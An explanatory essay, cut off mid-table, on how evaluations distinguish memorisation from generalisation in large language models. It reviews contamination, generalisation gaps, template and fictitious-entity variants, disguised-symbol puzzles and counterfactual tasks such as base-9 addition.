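# Separating generalisation from memorisation in evaluations of large language models

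## Two explanations of a good score, and three ways to test them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it rather than writing rules of grammar or arithmetic for it. In *SoK*, a survey of what such models memorise, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) divide the usual training into three stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of text in web pages, books and other documents from the pieces before it, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the true continuation more probable. In supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of procedure adjusts the weights using prompts paired with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning, the adjustments are based on ratings of the model's own answers.

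The pretraining text contains the line "47 + 35 = 82", probably many times, and also a page that explains how to carry a ten. Training scores only a model's predictions, so the model can lower its error either by storing the line or by learning some way to add.

When a trained model completes "47 + 35 =" with "82", there are two possible explanations. Memorisation is success that depends on the model having seen the item, or close variants of it, in training. Generalisation is success that comes from a rule or procedure that also works on cases unlike those in training. The answer is the same either way, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about how the model will do on other questions, which is usually what people want to learn from an evaluation.

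A correct output proves that a system can produce the answer, but not how it did so. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) traces this point to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, who considered a correct output only a first step. Hartmann and colleagues add that a model may be lucky, inventing a plausible answer that happens to be true. In their example, the training documents name a student's professor and the professor's university, but never mention where the student studies. A model that correctly names the student's university must have either combined the two facts or guessed. For most questions, nobody outside the company that trained the model knows what its training documents left out.

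### From recall to rule

Hartmann and colleagues see no clear line between memorisation and generalisation, and much of what models do falls somewhere between the two. The clearest case of memorisation is verbatim recall, in which the model continues a passage word for word from its training text. A model may also recall a template and fill in new values. If it has stored the solution to "Anna has 5 apples and buys 3 more", it can solve the same problem about Ben and his 7 pears by adding the numbers in the usual places, but it will wrongly add them when Ben gives pears away. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a looser form of reuse, in which a model patches together training passages that only partly overlap.

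Stored heuristics, small rules of thumb that work in combination, come further along. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four models, including Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, as they completed short arithmetic problems. They found no single subtraction algorithm for "226 − 68 =". Many of the model's neurons, its smallest computing units, each respond to a pattern in the numbers and make certain answers more likely. One activates when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of answers in that range. No single neuron determines the answer, but their combined effects produce 158. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and count it as neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

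Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes something similar when the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. This is neither a stored table of sums nor the column addition that schools teach. Such a mixture is more than recall, because it can handle sums that the training text never contained. But it is not guaranteed to work outside the range of numbers on which it formed, whereas column addition with carrying gives the right result for two numbers of any length.

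Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, point out that a model may draw a new inference using rules it remembers from training. They also removed the components of the open model OLMo 2's weights that were relatively more active on memorised passages. Fact recall and arithmetic got worse, while logical reasoning held up. At least in that model, arithmetic relied more on narrow, specialised storage than one would expect of a standard example of rule-following.

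Opinions differ on whether memorisation and generalisation lie on a continuous scale. *Generalization or Memorization* (2025) treats them as distinct solutions that a model can switch between. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that the internal circuits behind memorised noise seemed to contain the circuits for the general rule, as if memorisation had built on generalisation. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 argues for a spectrum and says the only sensible measure is how far a model can extrapolate from what it has seen. The disagreement matters less for test design than it might seem, because a score averages over whatever the model did on each question. Even two sharply separate mechanisms could therefore produce a gradual decline in scores as the questions become less familiar.

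### Seen the answer, or seen the method

A model may score well on a test because it has seen the answers, in which case the score can't be used to predict how it will do on other questions. It may instead have seen the method, like a pupil who learned to carry from worked examples and then adds 38 and 54 for the first time, which teachers don't consider cheating. People are never "starting from scratch", as *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) puts it when introducing a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers) built on invented rules.

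In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of two Cohere models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question. The answer appeared in these documents for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger, but for almost none of the mathematical questions. The documents for the mathematical questions often contained a procedure instead, such as a formula or code for the slope of a line, and a document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others. For these questions, the models had seen the method but apparently not the answer. The mathematical questions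 were easy and of types that the models could already solve reliably, so the result does not extend to hard ones.

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the credit a learned method earns should depend on how much practice it took. He separates skill at a task from the ability to acquire skill at new tasks, and defines intelligence as the efficiency of that acquisition. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can give a system any level of skill, which masks how little the system generalises. For example, nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that are useful for much else, whereas a program may play equally well using a method that is useful only for chess.

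Chollet also grades generalisation by how far it extends beyond the familiar. Local generalisation covers new cases of a familiar task, broad generalisation covers unforeseen situations across a whole field of activity such as driving, and extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. He also asks whether a task is new to the developer as well as to the system, because a developer who foresaw it may have prepared the system for it. He designed his benchmark of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, with these requirements in mind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a benchmark so closely tied to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class and not general intelligence. That is a fair objection to resting the whole definition on one test, but it does not undermine the distinction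 between having a skill and acquiring one. A harder problem in practice is that measuring how efficiently a model acquires skill requires knowing how much relevant practice its training supplied, and outsiders don't have that information for commercial language models.

The simplest way for a model to have seen an answer is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in its training data. A model cannot have seen the exact wording of a question written after its training cut-off, the date after which no new text entered its training data, but it may have seen the same problem in other words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call such rewordings semantic duplicates, to distinguish them from exact duplicates, and call training on them soft contamination. They found semantic duplicates of every problem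 in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, in the public training data of Olmo 3. Developers normally filter their data for test items, but none of the standard filters removed more than 6.5 per cent of the semantic duplicates.

They also describe an effect between memorisation and generalisation, which they call shallow generalisation. Training a model on duplicates of some items in a benchmark can raise its score on the other items, even when those were never in its training data, but mostly doesn't improve its scores on related benchmarks.

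### The generalisation gap

If memorisation raises a score, the score should fall when unfamiliar items replace familiar ones. The generalisation gap is the size of that fall, which researchers state as either a difference or a ratio. For example, if a model answers 90 of 100 familiar sums correctly and 72 of 100 matched unfamiliar ones, the difference is 18 percentage points, and the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar accuracy is 72/90, or 0.8.

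The same results expressed as errors give 28/10, or 2.8. Both ratios describe the same decline: an accuracy ratio below 1 or an error ratio above 1 means that the model did worse on unfamiliar items. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) defines the gap as a ratio of this kind and allows either sort of measure, so a reader has to check which one was used. The paper's own measure is a loss, the value that a move loses, so larger is worse. The choice of measure also affects how large the decline looks. A model that scores 99 per cent on familiar items and 98 per cent on unfamiliar ones has lost one percentage point of accuracy but doubled its errors.

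A gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar items is informative only if the two sets are otherwise equally hard. Both 47 + 35 and 38 + 54 require one carry into the tens column; comparing 47 + 35 with 31 + 54, which requires none, would mix the effects of familiarity and difficulty. Pleiss and colleagues add that the score on familiar items must exceed chance, since otherwise there is no success to explain. They equate memorisation with good performance on the kind of data seen in training, and generalisation with good performance on other kinds. These definitions make both easy to measure, but a high score on familiar items is not by itself evidence of memory. A model that calculated every answer afresh would also score well on those items, so the evidence comes from comparing its scores on familiar and unfamiliar ones.

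### One sum, three designs

Tests that try to separate the two explanations change a known task in one of three ways, all of which can be shown with simple arithmetic. (*Absurd World* (2026) divides tasks similarly, into symbols, actions and rules, and varies each independently.) Suppose that the model's training data included 47 + 35 = 82.

A same-structure version keeps the solution steps but changes the wording, names, numbers or symbols, as when an addition test uses new numbers, such as 38 + 54 = 92. A structurally novel task is one whose solution steps, as well as its surface, are meant to be absent from the training data. An invented operation comes closer to this, such as reversing the digits of the first number and then adding the second, so that 27 and 62 give 72 + 62 = 134. In a conflict task, the stated rule gives a different answer from the familiar one. If the instructions redefine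 "+" as multiplication, the rule response to 6 + 2 is 12, because it follows from applying the stated rule to the question as written. The associative response is 8, the answer prompted by the surface of the question because the two often occurred together in training.

| Item | If the model recalls stored items | If it fills in templates or blends heuristics | If it applies a procedure that works on any input |
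|---|---|---|---|
| 38 + 54 | A failure or a guess, unless this sum was stored too | 92, with more errors on rarer or longer numbers | 92, as reliably as on equally hard familiar sums |
| Reverse 27, then add 62 | A failure or a guess | Often 89, the ordinary sum, or a half-finished mixture | 134 |
| 6 + 2, where "+" means multiply | 8 | 8 | 12, if the procedure takes in the new definition |

Using new numbers is the mildest of these changes. There are only 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and the web very probably contains all of them, so a real test would need longer numbers. Two ten-digit numbers can be paired in about 80 billion billion ways. A drop in score on such items would be evidence against the model using a general procedure. If the score does not drop, that rules out word-for-word recall, but the model could still be filling in the new values in a memorised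 template.

Remembered sums do not help with the invented operation, but reversing digits and adding are both familiar steps, and only their combination is new. Structural novelty is therefore a matter of degree, in published tests as well. Ma and colleagues made the new operators in their benchmark by combining or adjusting classical ones. A model that returns 134 has shown that it can combine known steps when instructed to, but not that it can invent a method.

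In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) separated the effect of new names from that of less familiar rules. They used logical operators, which turn two true-or-false values into one. One operator, ZENT, was the well-known XOR (true when exactly one value is true) under an invented name. Others combined an invented name with a less common rule. On chains of five steps, none of the five models did significantly worse with ZENT than with XOR. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, scored 98.5 per cent on standard operators and 87.5 per cent on the less common ones, an 11-point gap that the invented names alone do not explain. GPT-4o scored 99.5 per cent on both, but its answers averaged 141 tokens (pieces of words) for the standard operators and 343 for the others, so a model can reach the same accuracy in quite different ways.

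In the conflict task, wrong answers are informative. An answer of 11 would be a slip, whereas 8 is the answer under the usual meaning of the plus sign. The test writer must choose the numbers carefully, since 2 + 2 gives 4 under either meaning and so could not show which one the model used. Fascendini and colleagues predict more generally that a solver that responds to how a problem looks will treat look-alikes the same way, while one that responds to what the problem requires will change strategy. However, a model that adds flawlessly also answers 8 if it overlooks the new definition. The task therefore tests a trained habit against a stated rule, which is not quite the same as testing looking up against calculating. People have such habits too, as when children over-apply a strategy they have just learned.

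A wrong answer may also have a simpler cause, such as an inability to multiply. Careful studies therefore include a control condition, an extra test of whether the model has the other skills the task needs. Here it would be enough to ask for 6 × 2, and for 6 + 2 without the redefinition.

Real versions of this item have existed for some years. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes a set of 1,244 questions by Xudong Shen that give instructions such as "Redefine π as 462" and then ask for the first digit of π. In every family of models tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest. *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* (2025) extended redefinition to all four arithmetic operations. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (early 2026) reported that GPT and Gemini models still used the standard meaning of "AB" to simplify a logical formula after the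 prompt had defined it as "A + B".

The strongest models now answer nearly all of Shen's questions correctly. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, reran the questions and found that GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8 per cent of items and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0 per cent, against 63.0 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When they removed the redefinition, both GPT models went back to the usual meaning on about 98 per cent of items, so they still had the familiar association and had followed the stated rule despite it.

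## New versions of known tasks with the structure kept

Test writers have four main ways to make a new version of a known task while keeping its structure. They write new items of the same kind after the training cut-off, put new names and numbers into a template of a known item, replace real people and places with fictitious ones, or disguise the letters or words of a puzzle. All four make it hard for a model to succeed by repeating a stored answer, but they differ in which looser kinds of memorisation they also rule out.

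| Way of making the new item | Example | Memorisation it removes | Memorisation it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a matched item after the cut-off | A new shopping problem, as hard as the old one | Recall of the old item and its answer | Templates for common kinds of problem |
| Filling a template | Anna's 5 apples become Ben's 7 pears | Recall of the old answer | The template itself |
| Replacing known entities | The Apollo programme under an invented name, with invented dates | Recall of facts about the real thing | Habits for handling that kind of text and question |
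| Disguising the symbols | A puzzle about Turkish with its letters exchanged | Recall of the puzzle, and knowledge of the language | The method for that type of puzzle, if the model recognises it |

### Writing new items after the cut-off

Much of the early work concerned GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models answered more than 95 per cent of its test questions correctly, but the questions had been public for three years. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems without using language models. They called the set GSM1k and kept it private.

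To make the new problems as hard as those in GSM8K, the researchers matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. They then asked 19 people to pick out the one new problem from a group of five. These people were right 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. Two early models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

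The 2024 model with the largest drop scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models scored lower at almost every size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models dropped little or not at all. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, as one would expect if they had partly memorised it. But even the affected models could do more than recall, since Phi-2 dropped 6 points and still solved over half of the new problems.

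The leading models may have shown no gap either because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data or because the models could solve such problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

### Judging rules by their text and purpose

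Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, wrote new items for judging whether somebody has broken a rule, a task with no agreed right answers. Earlier studies had found that models' verdicts correlate closely with people's, but the stories in those studies were already on the web, so the models might have been reproducing published human responses.

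Each story gives a rule and the reason for it. In one, a restaurant owner bans dogs to keep unruly pets from disturbing customers. Across the cases, a visitor violates the text of the rule, its purpose, both or neither.

| What the visitor violates | Published story | New story |
|---|---|---|
| Text and purpose | Joe brings an unruly dog | Vicky brings a noisy dog |
| Text only | Derek, who is blind, brings a guide dog | Louis, who has a disability, brings a service dog |
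| Purpose only | Bill brings a naughty monkey | Paula brings a squawking parrot |
| Neither | Steve has dinner with colleagues | Josh has lunch with a friend |

Three more scenarios, about vehicles in a park, shoes in a flat and the shooting of wild animals, bring each set to 16 cases. The researchers recruited 120 people and kept 115 after excluding those who gave incomplete responses or failed attention checks. Each person read either the published set or the new one and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the character had broken the rule. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B completed the same task in 240 separate runs each. None of these models had a cut-off later than May 2024, and the new stories went online after that.

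Text and purpose both affected the ratings given by people and by all four models, for the new stories as well as the published ones. The models could not have produced this result only by recalling ratings of the published stories.

The researchers had written the two sets of stories to be equivalent and preregistered a prediction that people would treat them alike. Instead, people gave the text less weight in the new stories. Violating the text raised their ratings by 3.08 points in the published set and 2.78 in the new one. All four models shifted in the same direction. Their text effects ranged from 3.08 to 4.2 points in the published set and from 2.62 to 3.54 in the new one. The models also gave more weight to purpose in the new set.

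This is stronger evidence than equal average ratings would have been. A model could roughly match people's averages with a crude template, such as a high rating for anyone who breaks the letter of a rule and a middling one for anyone who defeats only its purpose. That template would give Derek's guide dog and Louis's service dog the same rating, because both break only the letter of a rule. To shift as people did, a model must respond to some difference between the stories that even their writers had missed. The shift also couldn't have been described in any model's training data, since nobody had yet observed it.

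The shift among people was small, however. If the two sets were equivalent, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about one study in 28, and the effect accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in ratings. A shift can also go in only two directions, and the four models were probably trained on much the same text, so the agreement among their results is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Memorisation might even explain the models' shift. If their training data included the published stories and the human results, in which text counts for more than purpose, that could have strengthened the effect of text in the published set alone.

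A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. It tested Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 with varied instructions and sometimes a reversed rating scale. The new stories were online by then, so the models might have seen both sets. The shift appeared again in all four models. Their ratings also correlated more strongly with people's ratings on the new stories than on the published ones. If the models had relied on stored human ratings, those ratings should have helped more with the published stories, which had been public for longer.

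Nunes and colleagues also varied what the prompt said about time, where imitating people would be a mistake. People who must answer within 4 seconds give more weight to a rule's purpose, and people who must wait 15 seconds give more weight to its text. A model that outputs a single number does the same amount of computation whatever the prompt says about time, so it has no such reason to change its verdict. The verdicts of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did not change. Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus followed the human pattern in part, and in the newer group Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash followed it in full, which the researchers accept as a sign of possible memorisation. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 also reacted, but not as people do. The effects of time depended much more on how the instructions were worded than the effects of text and purpose did. A model may also have been predicting how a hurried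 person would answer, which requires no memory of the published study.

The last experiment varied the amount of extended reasoning, in which a model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. More reasoning had no detectable effect on the verdicts of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a modest effect on those of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers conclude that the models have a general ability to apply rules and usually don't need long deliberation to use it.

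### Filling templates with new names and numbers

Writing and checking new items by hand is slow, whereas a template can generate thousands. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates by marking the names and numbers that could change and adding conditions, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They then generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models.

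21 of the models scored higher on the original 100 questions than they typically did on the 50 new sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. The researchers saw the drops as a hint of contamination, and hypothesised that the models were reproducing reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

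A small drop in score on 100 questions may be due to chance. Suppose a model answers 95 of them correctly. Another 100 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much such scores typically vary. For a proportion *p* and *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.95 × 0.05/100) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. A drop of 3 points is only 1.4 standard errors, and researchers usually look for about two.

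Even this calculation treats the second score as exact. If the model answers 92 of another 100 unrelated questions correctly, the second score has a standard error of 2.7 points. The standard error of the difference is then √(2.2² + 2.7²) ≈ 3.5 points, which is larger than the 3-point drop. Each set would need about 540 questions for a fall from 95 to 92 per cent to reach two standard errors.

A model that misunderstands a question will probably get most of its versions wrong, so 50 versions of each of 100 questions are not equivalent to 5,000 independent questions. Comparing each original with its own versions helps because the question's difficulty largely cancels out, but the analysis must still account for the grouping of versions by question.

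Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, did this for 20 of the original models, all open and with fewer than 30 billion weights. Only 8 of the 20 had a statistically significant change in accuracy. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged the ranges to be similar. Four of the eight changes were no longer significant once the analysis accounted for number size. Number size also stopped mattering when the models wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. Only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, had changes for which the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

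With 100 originals, the test could easily miss a true loss of 2 or 3 points, so some of the 12 models without a significant drop may also have got slightly worse. Although 21 of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions, these are not 21 separate findings, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If the originals were a little easier, perhaps because they used smaller numbers, nearly every model would have scored lower on the new versions.

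Newer models still show the drop. In preliminary tests for *MathRobust-LV* (2025), all the then-recent models tested did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. The difference in number size between the two benchmarks also affects this comparison.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

Researchers can avoid depending on the original items by comparing new versions with one another. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, did this with a problem they call Alice in Wonderland. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They chose four pairs of small values for *N* and *M* and ran each pair at least 30 times with each model and prompt style.

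Most 2024 models rarely gave the right answer. The best averages were 59 per cent for GPT-4o, 51 for Claude 3 Opus and 48 for GPT-4. These are averages over four versions, and accuracy differed greatly between them. In one set of 60 runs per version, GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another. The difference is far too large to be sampling error, but we cannot tell from four versions how the model would do on others.

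Three control conditions kept the opening sentence but asked an easier question: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The answer to the last is also *M* + 1. Models that failed on the main problem did well on these, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The models could therefore handle the family relations and the addition, but did not reliably combine them when the question was about Alice's brother.

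A model that always counted Alice among her brother's sisters would do equally well with any small numbers. The differences are therefore good evidence against a general procedure, but they do not show that the model memorised the versions it solved. A mixture of heuristics, like the one Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic, could also work for some numbers and not others.

Models trained for extended reasoning did better, but many models' scores still varied from version to version. Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on a variant with male and female friends in place of siblings. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59 per cent on it, against 97 per cent on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems. A smaller model trained on R1's output scored 94 per cent on MATH-500 and 0.3 per cent on the friends variant. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70 per cent across this variant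 and two harder ones, and their scores varied only a little. The researchers note that they cannot rule out contamination for these two models, since OpenAI does not publish its training data.

### Replacing real entities with fictitious ones

A model may be able to answer questions about a famous subject without using the text it is given. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions on each. They generated 10 fictitious versions of every article, with new people, places, numbers and dates. Rules written for each article preserved the relations between these details, so that parts still added up to their totals and events stayed in order. The researchers also searched the web to check that the invented names did not belong to anything real.

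The main comparison uses reasoning questions whose answers change with the names and numbers. All nine models did significantly worse on these questions in the fictitious articles, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.67 to 92.30 per cent over all question types, making 1.78 times as many errors. This 3.4-point loss is close to the one in the calculation above, but it is statistically significant because the benchmark has 1,200 questions, each paired with its own fictitious versions.

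When the models made errors on the fictitious articles, they rarely gave the real answer. Real answers made up between 1.0 and 3.2 per cent of the errors on reasoning questions, depending on the model. They should have been more common if the models were ignoring the text and answering from memory. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps in some less direct way than recall of the answer.

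This check detects recall only when it leads to a wrong answer. An article about an invented space programme is unlikely to prompt a model to recall Apollo, so a model that relied on memory for the real article might lose that help and make ordinary mistakes. The low rate therefore does not show how much recall contributed to the scores on the real articles.

Unfamiliar names alone do not seem to explain the loss, since only three of the nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same in both versions. Extended reasoning did not remove the gap. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1 points at the low reasoning setting and 4.4 at the high one, and the difference between these two figures could be due to chance. Accuracy was lowest when about half of the entities were fictitious, so that stored facts about the real ones could conflict with the text.

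In *SynthWorlds*, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to whole collections of documents, building one about the real world and one about a synthetic world with identical connections between its entities. Models did better with the real-world documents. Giving them ways to acquire and integrate the missing knowledge narrowed but did not close the gap.

### Disguising the symbols

The UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, sets puzzles about languages that contestants are not expected to know. Contestants infer a language's rules from translated words or sentences and apply them to new examples. A model that has learned Welsh from the web can solve a Welsh puzzle without inferring the rules. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore disguises 82 of these problems by swapping letters in their words.

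Exchanging letters carelessly could make a puzzle unsolvable. For example, the Turkish suffix meaning "without" has four forms, and the last vowel of the word determines which one to use. The form -siz follows e or i, -suz follows o or u, and so on. A solver can find this pattern only if the vowels stay in their pairs, so the exchange may replace one pair with another but may not split a pair. Specialists wrote such rules for every problem. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved the problems in it. The benchmark has up to six disguised versions of each problem and 6,995 questions in total.

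The best models answered about 59 per cent of the original questions correctly. GPT-5 scored highest on the disguised questions, with 48 per cent. Its score fell to 29 per cent when the researchers counted only the version of each question on which it did worst, although the lowest of several scores will be below average even if they differ only by chance.

Unfamiliar spelling may make a puzzle harder, so Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned 172 people to original or disguised versions of six fairly easy problems. People scored 5.7 points lower on the disguised versions. On the same problems, models scored 8.6 points lower on average, but those trained for extended reasoning scored only 5.8 points lower, about the same as people. At least part of the gap on the full benchmark may therefore reflect the difficulty of reading unfamiliar spelling.

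The rest seems to come from knowledge of the languages. In one check, the researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzles. GPT-4o still answered about 7 per cent of the original questions correctly, against 1 per cent of the disguised ones, excluding the question types that are easiest to guess. In one case it simply translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. On the harder problems, the losses were also greater for languages with more speakers.

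Khouja and colleagues then gave some of the models five problems from the 2025 competition that were not yet online, and scores fell by a similar amount when the problems were disguised. The models could not have memorised these problems, so contamination cannot be the whole explanation. A model that knows Welsh can also handle sentences that nobody has written before, so using that knowledge is a form of generalisation, though not the ability that the problems should test. This kind of generalisation gap measures how much a model depends on prior knowledge, which includes more than memorised test items.

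Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, give a clearer case of a memorised puzzle. They used two famous logic puzzles whose solutions are on many websites. The solver places items such as pets, drinks and house colours in a five-by-five grid. Beyer and Reed kept the logic of every clue but replaced whole categories, for instance drinks with hobbies. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini filled in the original "Einstein" puzzle almost perfectly, but with all five categories replaced, they did little better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. DeepSeek-R1 still did well with two categories replaced, but got worse when more were replaced. There were only three versions of each altered puzzle, so the exact scores are uncertain, but a fall from nearly perfect to nearly random is hard to explain without recall.

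Disguising a task can have a much smaller effect on accuracy when the model has no famous solution to recall. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) covers 35 games in which models had to work out the position after several moves. Renaming the terms in the rules lowered accuracy only mildly. Accuracy fell least when the new names were random strings of letters and most when they were dictionary words, probably because the words' usual meanings conflicted with their roles in the game. The new names should therefore be meaningless, because otherwise the task also tests whether the model can ignore the words' usual associations.

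Several later models are no less accurate when symbols are disguised. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (2026) reports a test in which models had to prove statements about whole numbers in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with all the terms renamed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less accurate, while GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did not. All the models took longer, as GPT-4o had with the less common logical operators.

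### When the model has stored the template

A model can pass a same-structure test by memorising the template. Nezhurina and colleagues published the Alice problem in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The model solved all four versions almost every time, and also a version with Bob in Alice's place. The researchers then gave it an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. The structure was very similar and the answer was still *M* + 1, but the success rate collapsed.

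They suspected that the published problem had entered the model's training data, though a month is a short time for that to happen and they could not inspect the data. They did show that such training would have this effect. Llama 3.1 8B originally got almost none of the four versions right. After further training on examples from the Alice template, mixed with ordinary instructions, it solved most of the four nearly every time, and the Bob version too. It still failed when Alice and Bob appeared together. The training examples included the four tested versions, so some of the success may have been recall, but the Bob version required at least a change of name.

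Anyone who had tested the retrained model only on those versions would have concluded that it could solve the problem in general. Thousands more versions from the same template would not have corrected this mistake, because a model that has stored the template can solve every item that fits it. A test can expose the stored template only by changing something the template keeps fixed. It might change a rule of the task, as in base-9 addition, or make a famous puzzle so trivial that the usual solution is wrong.

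## Familiar tasks with a changed rule

A changed-rule task explicitly replaces a rule, such as counting in base ten, that every ordinary version of the task shares. Researchers often call it a counterfactual task because the model must work out what would follow if the rule were different.

### Addition in base 9

People usually write numbers in base 10, where each place is worth ten times the place to its right. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the one to its right, so 27 in base 9 means two nines and seven ones, or 25 in base 10.

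To add 27 and 62 in base 9, the solver starts with the ones column, where 7 + 2 makes nine. Base 9 has no digit for nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 also makes nine, so the solver again writes 0 and carries 1, which gives 100. Converting to base 10 confirms the answer, since 27 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and their sum is 81, or 9 × 9, which is written 100 in base 9.

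Anyone who can add in base 10 knows almost all of these steps. The only change is that a column carries at nine instead of ten. A memorised routine that always carries at ten would still work on a new pair of base-10 numbers, but in base 9 it gives 89, which is not a valid base-9 number.

The familiar answer therefore competes with the right one, as in a conflict task, but other errors are possible. For example, a solver who carries at nine in the first column and then forgets the new rule gets 90.

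### Eleven tasks under two sets of rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied this idea to 11 tasks, including addition, programming, logic, chess and guitar chords. They describe a task as a function *f*<sub>w</sub> that turns an input *x* into an output under a set of conditions *w*. If *f* is addition and *x* is the pair 27 and 62, the output is 89 when *w* is base 10 and 100 when *w* is base 9. A model with a general procedure for *f* should do about equally well under both sets of conditions, provided the two are equally hard.

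Wu and colleagues only needed the changed conditions to be less common than the usual ones, not new to the model. For example, guitarists sometimes retune their strings, and the programming language MATLAB numbers the items in a list from 1, whereas Python starts from 0.

A model might fail a task because it has not understood the new rule. Each task therefore has a comprehension check, a control condition with an easier question under the same instructions. For base 9, the model had to name the next whole number, such as 20 after 18. For a version of chess with the knights and bishops swapped, it had to say where those pieces start.

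The researchers tested four models from 2023, of which GPT-4 was generally the strongest. These are its percentage scores on six of the tasks when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting what a Python program outputs | List positions start from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
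| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Locating objects from compass directions | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | Exactly two cards must share a number | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

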